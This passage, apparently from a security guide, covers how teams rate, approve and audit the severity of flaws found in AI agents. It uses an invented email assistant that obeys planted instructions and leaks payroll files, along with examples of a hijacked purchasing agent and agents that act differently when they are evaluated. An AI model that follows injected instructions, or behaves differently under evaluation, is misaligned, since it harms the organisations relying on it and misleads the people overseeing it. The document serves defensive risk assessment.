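In *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings*, Goldberg and Engelberg (2026) measured how much a finding's context can change its severity. They work for Sola Security and used an AI system they designed to regrade findings from two commercial products that check cloud accounts against fixed rules. A typical rule flags a network setting that lets any address connect to an administrator's port.

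These products pay no attention to the setting when they assign severity. Across 599 rules and 99,073 findings, every rule always gave the same rating. Goldberg and Engelberg took the 9,967 findings rated high in eight live environments and had their system investigate each one:

1. It proposed a realistic way for an attacker to exploit the weakness.
2. It looked up the flagged resource, whatever was connected to it, and what other security products had reported.
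3. It raised, lowered or kept the rating and recorded the evidence.

The system changed the rating of 75.1% of the findings, lowering 58.5% and raising 16.6%. Goldberg and Engelberg looked more closely at 4,772 regraded findings where the fact that decided the new rating could be confirmed in a cloud account. Of these, 66% became medium, 20% critical, 12% low and 2% informational. The most common reason for a change was that the flagged resource wasn't attached to anything (32%). In another 25%, the resource couldn't be reached from the internet. The main reason for raising a rating was that a public exposure turned out to be real (19%).

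One finding concerned a service that contained a vulnerable package. The system lowered the rating to medium because no copies of the service were running, but no lower because someone could start the service again. In another environment, where the service was running and using the package, the system raised the same rule's rating to critical.

Of 138 rules, 62 produced some findings whose ratings the system raised and others whose ratings it lowered, and 57 of those rules did so within a single environment. A company therefore couldn't correct the ratings by adjusting each rule once. In 49% of the cases with a recorded investigation, the deciding fact lay outside the flagged resource, so a reviewer who opened only that resource would have missed it. In 19%, the fact was available only in another product.

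The facts behind the ratings were mostly accurate. Goldberg and Engelberg checked them against live cloud accounts, and 99.4% of the facts they could settle were correct. If every fact they couldn't settle were wrong, the figure would be 81.8%. These checks covered only one of the two products.

But a rating based on a correct fact can still be wrong. Goldberg and Engelberg had no records of attacks, so they can't show that attackers were more likely to exploit findings whose ratings the system raised, or less likely to exploit those whose ratings it lowered. They also didn't measure how often the system missed an important fact, such as when a server is unreachable by the route the system examined but may be reachable by another.

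The direction of the changes partly reflects the study's design. The sample contained only findings rated high, so it couldn't include medium ones that deserved a higher rating. The system also needed less evidence to lower a rating than to raise one. It could lower a rating after observing one protection, but to raise one it needed positive evidence of greater danger and had to check for firewalls or other protections. The study is therefore good evidence that setting affects severity, but weak evidence that vendors' high ratings are usually too high.

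The findings concerned cloud settings, so the percentages don't apply to agents, but the general result probably does because agents' file access and connections to other systems vary similarly between deployments. One difference is that a reviewer can look up an agent's permissions but has to run tests to learn how often its model follows planted instructions.

### Objections to giving the team the final word

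Members of the approving team may find it hard to delay the agent's release when their own managers support it. NIST's rule that the owner can't also be the approver helps, and so does letting a senior manager accept a flaw without changing its rating. A manager who wants the release then has to sign for a high-severity flaw instead of pressing an analyst to rate it medium.

That manager may want the release too. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) therefore recommends that a group outside the technology leadership, such as internal audit or a board risk committee, oversee decisions about how agents are set up. This oversight makes a bad decision harder to hide, though it doesn't remove the pressure to release.

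Security staff may know the company's network well but have little idea how the agent chooses its actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can behave differently when they are being evaluated, so a good test record may mislead the team. If a vendor hosts the agent, the team may be unable to inspect some parts of it.

The team can judge the possible harm without predicting the model's behaviour by assuming that the model will sometimes obey an attacker and asking what the agent could then do. OpenAI recommends tracing the path from untrusted text to a harmful action and finding the independent control that limits the damage. This works if the control is outside the model, such as a mail server that blocks certain attachments. If the only protection is an instruction to the model, the team doesn't know enough to lower the rating.

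Two teams in one company may rate the same flaw differently, which looks arbitrary to the people whose projects the teams delay. Goldberg and Engelberg's results suggest that some of these differences are correct, because the same flaw can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. If both teams start from the same technical rating and record each answer they change, a reviewer can tell whether they disagreed about the facts or about how to judge them. If they disagreed about how to judge the facts, they need common rules and practice cases.

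The most serious objection is that a team allowed to use its judgement can misuse it by rating a flaw down so that it passes. FedRAMP requires cloud providers to rate each flaw by its likely effect on government customers, from N0 for almost none to N5 for the worst. It generally recommends that agencies review overdue and accepted flaws only if they are rated above N2. A provider can therefore keep a flaw out of that review by rating it N2 instead of N3. Lunato and Hughes complain that the rules still let providers set the rating arbitrarily.

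FedRAMP warns that recklessly or deliberately misjudging whether attackers could exploit a flaw will count against a provider's certification. But it expects to discover bad judgement when someone exploits the flaw, which is too late for the customers affected. A company can act earlier by requiring a second person to approve any lowered severity rating that allows an agent to pass a gate, and by having an auditor recheck a sample of those ratings.

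For a release decision, the approving team should also require at least as much evidence to lower a rating as to raise it, which is a different standard from the one in the cloud study. A rating that is too low may put a dangerous agent into service, whereas one that is too high may delay a launch. People who know they can openly ask a manager to accept a flaw also have less reason to disguise it.

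### What the approval record should contain

A good record lets someone who wasn't involved understand the decision and notice when it no longer applies. It needs the following:

- the original rating, with the scale, its version and the scoring answers
- the changed rating and the answers that changed
- the reason for each change and the evidence for it
- the decision and any conditions
- the names of the people who rated the flaw and accepted the risk
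- an expiry date
- the events that reopen the decision

Keeping the original rating is essential, but FedRAMP's reporting rules let a provider eventually stop reporting it. While a provider is still working on a flaw, it must report past and present ratings and the date of each reduction. Once it classes the flaw as accepted, it need only report the current rating and an explanation. An agency reading that later report might not learn that the provider once rated the flaw N4.

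Evidence should be something that another person can check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes an assessment form for collecting evidence, such as a register of the permissions each agent holds, rather than assertions. For example, a dated list of the folders an assistant can open, exported from the file server, would let another person check the assertion that "the assistant has limited access."

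An expiry date stops a temporary exception from becoming permanent. Baylor University's *Transforming Risk to Resilience with Agentic AI Governance* recommends that any exception to the usual limits on an agent's access or to human oversight have an expiry date, a business reason, an executive's acceptance and compensating controls. Permission to run the agent should end on that date unless someone renews it. FedRAMP, by contrast, requires a provider to class a flaw as accepted if the provider hasn't fully fixed or mitigated it within 192 days of evaluating it. Customers then know that the flaw is likely to remain, but a flaw can get this label because of a missed deadline, without anyone deciding that the risk is acceptable.

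Some changes should prompt the security team to reconsider its decision before it expires. OpenAI recommends another review when an agent gains new tools, data access or autonomy, or when it moves to an environment that could change its impact. It notes that an update can add write access to a read-only connection, so an agent may become more dangerous even if the company using it changes nothing. OWASP also lists new models and memory stores as reasons for another review, and NIST lists a change of authorizing official.

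The Australian agency and its partners give an example of what can happen without such reviews. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access and checks its permissions only at the start. Other agents gradually come to rely on it. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments, while the logs look normal.

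*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends treating changes to an agent's prompts as changes to a live system and reassessing the risk. Reopening every decision after every small edit would overwhelm most teams, so for a minor edit the team could repeat the attack that led to the original finding and do a full review only if the result or the permissions have changed. The team would need to run the attack many times, because a few failed attempts are weak evidence that a new model has fixed the flaw.

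### Two approvals for the email assistant

Suppose a company's finance office wants the email assistant to help with its mail, and the sales department wants it to reply automatically to people who ask for brochures. The same finding, 3 successes in 20 runs, applies to both deployments. The operations director has authority to accept the risk and owns neither deployment.

| | Finance office | Brochure requests |
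|---|---|---|
| Files it can open | Payroll records and draft contracts | Brochures, some unpublished |
| Technical rating | 8.2, high | 8.2, high |
| Adjusted rating | 8.2, high | 6.3, medium |
| Reason | Nothing in this deployment reduces the harm | It can reach only documents of low sensitivity |
| Evidence | Exported permissions and the test record | Exported permissions and failed attempts to open other folders |
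| Decision | Refused | Approved with conditions |
| Decided by | Operations director | Operations director |
| Expiry | None, since there is no approval | 90 days |
| Reopens if | The owner removes the sensitive files or restricts outside mail | The assistant gets a new folder, tool or model, or an attack succeeds |

The sales department's first request didn't justify the lower rating because it gave the assistant access to the whole sales mailbox as well as one folder of brochures. The mailbox contained customers' prices and contracts, and an attacker could have asked for those messages instead of a brochure. The team kept the rating at high until the department moved the assistant to a separate inbox, where it can read only the message it is answering.

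The conditions for the sales department keep the harm low. The mail server, which the assistant can't control, blocks any attachment that isn't in the brochure folder. For the first two weeks, the assistant handles a tenth of the requests while staff check what it sends. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* describes a similar approach: starting with a small group, watching the activity records and then expanding access.

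The finance director wants the assistant before the end of the month but can't accept the risk, because the finance office owns the deployment. The operations director could accept it with the rating still at high, but refuses because nobody can undo a payroll leak and narrowing the assistant's access would take only an afternoon. The Australian agency and its partners would go further, since they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

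The finance director then suggests that an employee approve every outgoing email. This would help, but the team would have to test it before lowering the rating. OpenAI points out that approving a message doesn't undo the agent's reading of sensitive data or stop that data from leaking by another permitted route. For example, if the assistant can also send calendar invitations, it could put salaries in an invitation.

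The two deployments score 9.1 and 8.1 on AIVSS before any allowance for defences. A rule that blocked every finding rated high or critical would stop both, even though the second could leak little more than an unpublished brochure.

Two months later, the sales department asks to add a folder of customer contracts so that the assistant can answer questions about renewals, which reopens the decision. The model and the attack haven't changed, but the confidentiality answer goes back to high and the score to 8.2. The assistant can keep sending brochures under the old approval, but it can't access the new folder until the department limits what an attacker could take from it or the operations director accepts the higher risk.

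## How teams make their severity ratings consistent

Two teams can follow the same approval rules and still rate the same flaw differently, often because each fills gaps in the evidence with its own assumptions. Teams can reduce these differences with written definitions, reference cases, independent ratings and regular re-rating. Hardly anyone has tested these methods on flaws found in AI agents, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary software, medicine and other kinds of AI evaluation. That evidence suggests that a team should start by giving every rater the same facts about the system.

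### Written definitions and reference cases

A good definition describes a severity level in terms that raters can check. Raters can check whether "an outsider obtains confidential data about several people", but with "serious harm to the business" each rater has to decide what is serious. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends categories specific enough for two experts to apply independently, with examples that include borderline cases and counterexamples. The most useful examples are cases on which experts initially disagreed. For the invented email assistant, a counterexample might be a run where it quotes the planted instruction in a summary but doesn't act on it.

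*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) suggests how much a written definition can help. It used language models to grade the severity of errors in AI-written clinical notes. Two models from different families reached an agreement (kappa) of 0.66 when they used a written rubric. Two models from the same family reached 0.18 without one. The rubric may not explain the whole gap, since the pairs differed, but one would expect related models to agree more easily.

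The rubric also made both models grade more severely. A team that introduces new definitions may therefore see more critical findings even if its agents haven't changed, so it can't reliably compare the new totals with the old ones. Definitions also don't help people who have never consulted them, which was the case for about 30% of Wunder and colleagues' participants.

Teams can keep a library of past findings with their agreed ratings and the reasons for them. A rater finds the closest case and decides whether the new finding is more or less severe. OWASP publishes ten worked examples for AIVSS that explain each factor score. In *Beyond the Mandate*, raters practised on two examples and then agreed closely, but the study had no comparison group that skipped the practice.

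In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) found that worked examples generally helped language models answer questions about software flaws. The models they tested are long out of date, and people may learn from examples differently.

Reference cases can mislead raters who match findings to them by surface similarity. Two findings may both be described as "the agent forwarded a document" even though one agent can open payroll records and the other only brochures. Each case should therefore include the agent's permissions, the data at stake, the number of runs and the version of the severity scale.

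### Independent ratings

Raters should choose a level before they see the testing tool's label, just as Elastic's second AI reviewer scores a report before it sees the first score. Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgement, made the same point in an interview with the bank UBS, saying that investigators learn more from witnesses to a crime if the witnesses can't talk to each other first.

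*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities of language models, shows how much a tool's rating might influence human raters. Three specialists in chemical and biological safety scored 50 harmful responses without seeing the AI judge's scores, and they agreed well with one another (intraclass correlation 0.85). The judge ranked the responses in a broadly similar order but scored them 18.4 points higher. Some specialists would probably have scored closer to the judge if they had seen its scores first, but the study had no group that did, so it can't show how much closer.

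Hiding the label has little downside, since the tool can reveal it after the person has saved a rating. A large gap between the label and the rating is a reason to look again, because the tool may have recorded something the person missed.

A second independent rater exposes disagreements, and a third can settle them. If each rater is right 70% of the time on a question with two possible answers, and their errors are unrelated, two raters will both be right 49% of the time and disagree 42% of the time. If a third rater decides the disagreements, the team gets the right answer 78% of the time and needs an average of 2.42 ratings per finding. Most teams can't do that for every finding, but they could do it for findings near the level that blocks a release.

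Adding raters makes the result worse if most of them share a misunderstanding, as Wunder and colleagues' participants did about the scope of cross-site scripting flaws. Only 39% of those participants gave FIRST's recommended answer. Two such raters, with a third to break ties, would reach it only 34% of the time, slightly less often than a single rater.

The third rater needs a rule for cases where the evidence is unclear. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 60% of 30 scores and were within one point on 97%. Many of their disagreements were about controls they could read about in the documentation but couldn't inspect, such as a security scan that might not actually block a release. Ambiguous cases got the lower score. A team rating agent flaws could likewise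 ignore any defence that the owner can't demonstrate.

A third rater is less useful when people disagree about what an AI system should be allowed to do. The mental health experts in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* disagreed in this way, and averaging their severity ratings raised reliability only from 0.19 to 0.41. In such cases, someone with authority has to choose the principle the raters will apply.

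### Re-rating old findings

Raters can become stricter or more lenient over time without noticing. To detect this drift, a team can mix a few old findings into the normal queue with the previous ratings hidden. The raters should get the original evidence, because a change in the agent's permissions since then would be a good reason for a different rating even without drift.

In *ADAPTS* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of psychiatric interviews, the researchers trained human raters to a required level of agreement, then held weekly calibration sessions to limit drift. A senior clinician re-rated recordings with large discrepancies without seeing the earlier scores. This is a sensible model for security teams, but the researchers didn't compare these raters with a group that had no weekly sessions.

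If a team re-rates old findings and nearly all the changes go in one direction, its standard has probably changed. If the changes go both ways, as they did when Wunder and colleagues' participants re-rated flaws nine months later, the raters are inconsistent and need clearer rules or a second opinion. Re-rating can't show whether the old or the new rating is right.

### A decision tree instead of a score

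Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the CVSS score with a decision tree. The rater answers a few questions with fixed options, and the answers determine an action, so the result is a priority rather than a severity level. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues proposed SSVC in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (2019) to avoid some of the problems with CVSS. They described their trees as a hypothesis and invited others to test them.

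CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization Guide* (2022) contains a version for US governments and critical infrastructure. This version has four possible results. "Track" and "Track*" both mean fixing the flaw on the normal update schedule, with closer monitoring for Track*. "Attend" means fixing it sooner and involving supervisors, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible and involving the organisation's leaders.

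The table follows the email assistant through CISA's tree, assuming it reads new mail unprompted and can open payroll records.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone exploiting the flaw? | Public proof of concept | Nobody has attacked this assistant, but CISA also uses this value for flaws with a well-known method of attack |
| Can an attacker automate the attack? | Yes | A program can find addresses and send the messages |
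| What is the technical impact? | Partial | Each successful message exposes one document and doesn't give the attacker control of the assistant |
| What is the effect on the mission and public well-being? | Low | The finance office can work without the assistant, and the harm is below CISA's thresholds, such as bankrupting several people |

The result is "Track", so a flaw that scores 8.2 on CVSS and 9.1 on AIVSS could wait for a routine update. If attackers started using it, the result would change to "Attend". The tree's results depend heavily on current attacks and on harm to essential public services, so a leaked payroll file at one company has little effect on them. A company that wants to protect its payroll would have to redefine the last question or change the results attached to the answers.

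*Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance*, from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, encourages organisations to adapt SSVC but advises them not to change the existing questions, definitions or answer options. Keeping these the same helps different teams compare answers. Under this advice, a company with an unusual concern should add a question or change the results rather than redefine "material harm".

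### How far SSVC users agree

CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees* describes a small test of an early version. Six analysts assessed nine flaws in ordinary software, once as the supplier and once as an organisation using the product. Working alone from the same information sheet for each flaw, they recorded their answers and evidence. They then met to discuss differences and could change their answers. CERT/CC calculated agreement after the meeting, using Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

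| Question or result | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| State of exploitation | 0.81 |
| Technical impact | 0.68 |
| Exposure of the system | 0.48 |
| Value of the product to its supplier | 0.26 |
| Impact on the organisation's mission | 0.15 |
| Impact on safety | 0.12 |
| Final priority for the supplier | 0.23 |
| Final priority for the user | 0.30 |

The analysts agreed well on questions they could answer from public facts but poorly on questions about consequences. The kappas aren't strictly comparable, because the mission and safety questions had five options and others had two or three. Even so, agreement on the final priority was low for a method meant to help people decide what to do.

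Five of the six analysts had helped write SSVC, which probably raised agreement. CERT/CC made about ten changes after the test, such as dropping the question about product value and adding advice on how to judge safety and mission impact. It didn't repeat the test, so nobody knows whether the changes worked.

The test showed that SSVC can rank flaws very differently from CVSS. A flaw in an insulin pump scored 5.3 on CVSS, but the analysts' most common SSVC answers led to a recommendation to fix it outside the normal schedule. A flaw in financial software scored 8.8 but, under SSVC, could wait for a scheduled update.

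A team can check its raters against the SSVC answers CISA has published for thousands of flaws. However, Al Haddad and colleagues point out that those answers omit mission and well-being, because the answer depends on the organisation. The team therefore has no published answers to check against on the question where its raters most need practice.

CISA also offers no "unknown" option and tells analysts to choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events. This lets analysts decide when a fact is missing, but two raters who lack the same fact may assume different things. Recording each assumption lets the team see where raters differed.

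### The draft SSVC for AI agents

OWASP is developing an SSVC approach to agents to complement AIVSS scores. CERT/CC's *AIVSS* contains a draft decision tree with three questions. The first covers exploitation, defined much as in CISA's version of SSVC. The second, "agentic impact level", classes the agent as a copilot, a specialist or a prime mover, depending on how independent and powerful it is. The third rates "systemic impact" as contained, significant or critical. The tree has four possible results: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle and immediate.

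CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* recommends setting the agent's level once for the whole system and reviewing it after major changes. Raters then don't have to argue about autonomy for each finding, which should make their ratings more consistent. But a mistake in the level would affect every finding about that agent, so setting the level deserves more care than rating a single finding.

The email assistant counts as a specialist because it can act on its own within a limited area. A payroll leak would have a significant impact because it could damage the company's reputation and disrupt its work. If the attack method is well known, the result is "out-of-cycle", meaning a fix before the next scheduled update. If the assistant could open only brochures, the impact would be contained and the result would be "scheduled".

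Raters could easily dispute the answer for exploitation. A rater who thinks a private test isn't a public proof of concept would answer "none", and the payroll flaw would drop to "scheduled" too. The draft needs an example that settles whether every prompt injection counts as a well-known attack. CERT/CC hasn't published a test of how much raters agree when using this tree, and the tree's introduction is still a placeholder.

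A different tool, *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, links each flaw to the AIVSS risk factors that the team has assessed. It sorts flaws first by whether a factor is present, uncertain or unassessed, then by CVSS severity. This avoids doing arithmetic on severity labels and makes gaps in the assessment visible. But it also ranks a low-severity flaw linked to a confirmed factor above a critical flaw linked to an unassessed one. A team using it should assess the factors behind its critical flaws before trusting the order.

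### Noise audits

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) examines unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. It recommends a noise audit, in which many people judge the same cases independently and an analyst measures how far their answers differ. Nobody needs to know the right answers, so the method suits agent findings.

*The ironically quiet threat plaguing organizations*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the median difference between the prices underwriters at an insurance company set for identical policies was 55%. Claims adjusters' payouts for identical claims differed by 43%. The underwriters' figure was about five times what most of them and their managers had expected. People seldom see a colleague judge the same case, so an organisation's staff can disagree widely without anyone knowing.

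strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* explains the three kinds of noise that the book distinguishes. Level noise occurs when some people are stricter overall, pattern noise when they respond differently to particular cases, and occasion noise when one person's judgement changes from day to day. The distinction helps a team choose a remedy. Reference cases may help a rater who is always strict, while a disagreement confined to one type of finding more likely calls for a clearer rule.

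The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* advises organisers to ask managers in advance how much disagreement they would accept, and to get them to commit to the results. It says participants should work separately but at the same time, and their answers should stay anonymous. It also recommends calling the exercise a decision-making study, so that people don't change their behaviour to look consistent.

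### A small audit with invented numbers

Suppose five raters in one company each assess the same ten agent findings alone, without seeing the tool's labels, and record the assumption behind each rating. The ratings below are invented. They are listed in order from rater A to rater E, with L, M, H and C standing for low, medium, high and critical.

| Finding | Main point in dispute | Before | After |
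|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant forwards a payroll file | Permissions | M H C H M | M H H H H |
| Coding agent runs a planted command | Permissions | M H C C H | H C C C C |
| Purchasing agent approves a fake invoice | Permissions | M H C C H | H H C H H |
| Recruitment agent sends a CV to an outsider | Permissions | L M H H M | M M M M M |
| Support agent reveals another customer's order | Success rate | M M H H M | M M H H M |
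| Sales agent offers an unauthorised discount | Success rate | L M M M M | L M M M M |
| Research agent repeats a planted false claim | Worst or typical outcome | L L M L L | L L M L L |
| File agent deletes a shared folder | Worst or typical outcome | H H C H H | H H C C H |
| Calendar agent reveals meeting titles | None | L L L L L | L L L L L |
| Administration agent creates a new administrator | None | C C C C C | C C C C C |

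Five raters form ten pairs for each finding, which makes 100 pairs in all. In the first round, the raters in 50 pairs chose the same level. The next table shows the source of the 50 disagreements.

| Point in dispute | Disagreeing pairs before | Disagreeing pairs after |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 32 | 12 |
| Success rate | 10 | 10 |
| Worst or typical outcome | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 32 |

According to the raters' notes, the disagreements about permissions arose because rater A assumed the access of the test account, which held dummy files, while rater C assumed the access the agent would have in live use. The company then adds one rule that raters must use the live permissions and the tester must attach a list of them. When the raters rate the same findings again two months later, agreement rises from 50% to 68%, and Fleiss' kappa from 0.33 to 0.57.

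Disagreements on the six findings that didn't involve permissions rose slightly, from 18 pairs to 20, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the improvement on the others. The increase came from occasion noise: rater D changed the rating of the deleted folder from high to critical without any new information.

The new rule didn't remove every difference between A and C. In the first round, C rated eight findings higher than A did, four of them by two levels. In the second, C rated seven higher, all by one level. A rule about success rates would be a sensible next change, and reference cases might also narrow the remaining gap, but if the company introduced both at once, it couldn't tell which had worked.

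### Rules for agent findings

An agent's behavior varies from run to run and depends heavily on its permissions, so raters need some rules that severity scales for ordinary software don't include.

The team should set the number of test runs in advance. A tester who stops at the first success will tend to report too high a rate, and one who stops after a few failures may miss the flaw. The right number depends on how low a success rate the team wants to detect. The table shows how many runs must all fail for the team to be 95% confident that the true success rate is below a given level, assuming that runs are independent.

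| Success rate to rule out | Runs, all of them failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

A team might run an attack 59 times against an agent with access to confidential files and 29 times against one with access to public documents. These numbers apply only to that attack and that version of the agent, and a better attack could still succeed.

Raters also have to know which success rate to use. The rate for a single attempt is easiest to measure, but an attacker may get many attempts. When an attack only occasionally gives total control, CISA lets analysts treat the impact as partial only if the attacker can't reasonably make enough attempts to succeed. By that standard, a 15% success rate is more dangerous if the attacker can keep sending emails than if the first failure locks them out.

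The team should report the success rate for the strongest attack it tried, because an average over weak attacks makes the agent look safer than it is. It should also keep this rate separate from the severity level, because the rate affects likelihood, not harm. A rating of "high, 3 successes in 20 runs" gives the owner more information than a single "medium" that combines the two.

A reasonable rule for rating the outcome is to use the worst result an attacker could deliberately cause and record the typical result beside it. If the attacker can choose which document the assistant forwards, the team should base the rating on the most sensitive one within reach, but the typical document is a better guide when the choice is effectively random. Raters shouldn't count worse outcomes that depend on several further failures nobody has demonstrated.

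The permission list given to raters should come from the live system or, before release, from the access the owner has requested. In CERT/CC's informal testing, disagreements about a result often turned out to be disagreements about the scenario. *Beyond the Mandate* dealt with this by scoring each threat separately for every system design it applied to. Likewise, a company with three versions of the email assistant should give its raters three permission lists, even if the attack is the same.

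### Where consistent ratings can still be wrong

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) tested three AI judges on a severity scale for agents' actions. The judges agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91, and each matched the reference rating in more than 85% of cases. But all three misrated every attack at the top level, where one harmful action led to a worse one. They detected the worst single action, such as sending data outside the company, but missed the escalation that followed. An audit that measured only agreement would have missed these errors.

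People could misjudge an escalating attack if the form asks only for the worst action. A rule to rate the whole sequence would help, and the team could test the rule by including a few escalating attacks among its reference cases.

Relying on past decisions can also preserve errors. Elastic's triage system demands more evidence for types of report that its engineers have usually rejected. This saves time if the engineers were right. If they had wrongly rejected many reports of one type, the system would reject similar ones, and those rejections would seem to confirm the earlier ones. A team can catch these errors by having someone recheck a random sample of rejected reports without seeing the earlier decisions.

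Fixed rules may not cover harms that nobody foresaw when writing them. Suppose a planted message makes the email assistant leave complaints about one supplier out of every summary. No file leaves the company and the original emails are intact, so raters using a definition based on theft and deletion would give the finding a low rating, even though managers might renew a bad contract. Raters need a way to mark a finding as "not covered by the rules" and send it to someone who can change the rules. If several raters use that option for similar findings, the definition needs revising.

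### Testing ratings against outcomes

The best way to check a rating is to compare it with what happens afterwards. For ordinary software, researchers can compare scores with CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS, SSVC, Microsoft's exploitability index and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) on 600 flaws that Microsoft patched in 2024. EPSS estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days.

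*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the discouraging results. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. Of the flaws that attackers later used, just 19.9% had ever had an EPSS score above 0.5, and more than 22% had no EPSS score before the attacks began. The other three systems instead put too many flaws in their high-priority groups.

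Such tests work better for predictions of exploitation than for severity ratings, because attackers may never use a critical flaw. To test severity ratings, a team needs details that companies rarely publish about the harm from successful attacks: which records leaked, how long systems were down and what the recovery cost.

No public dataset appears to link the severity ratings of individual findings about agents to later attacks or losses. The earlier comparison of OWASP's expert ranking with reported incidents covered broad categories of risk, so it can't show whether a particular finding deserved a high rating.

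A company can collect some of this information itself by recording each rating alongside any later attempts, successful attacks, losses and near misses. Teams usually fix critical findings first, though, so those findings may cause less harm than medium ones that stay open for months. A simple comparison would then make the ratings look wrong, even though this pattern would be a sign that they had worked.

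Staged attacks are a quicker way to test ratings. The team could put decoy files in a copy of the live system, with the same permissions, and ask raters to predict what an attacker could take through the email assistant. Testers would then try to steal the files. If the raters expected only brochures to leak but a decoy payroll file reached the outside address, the rating was too low, even if every rater had agreed on it.
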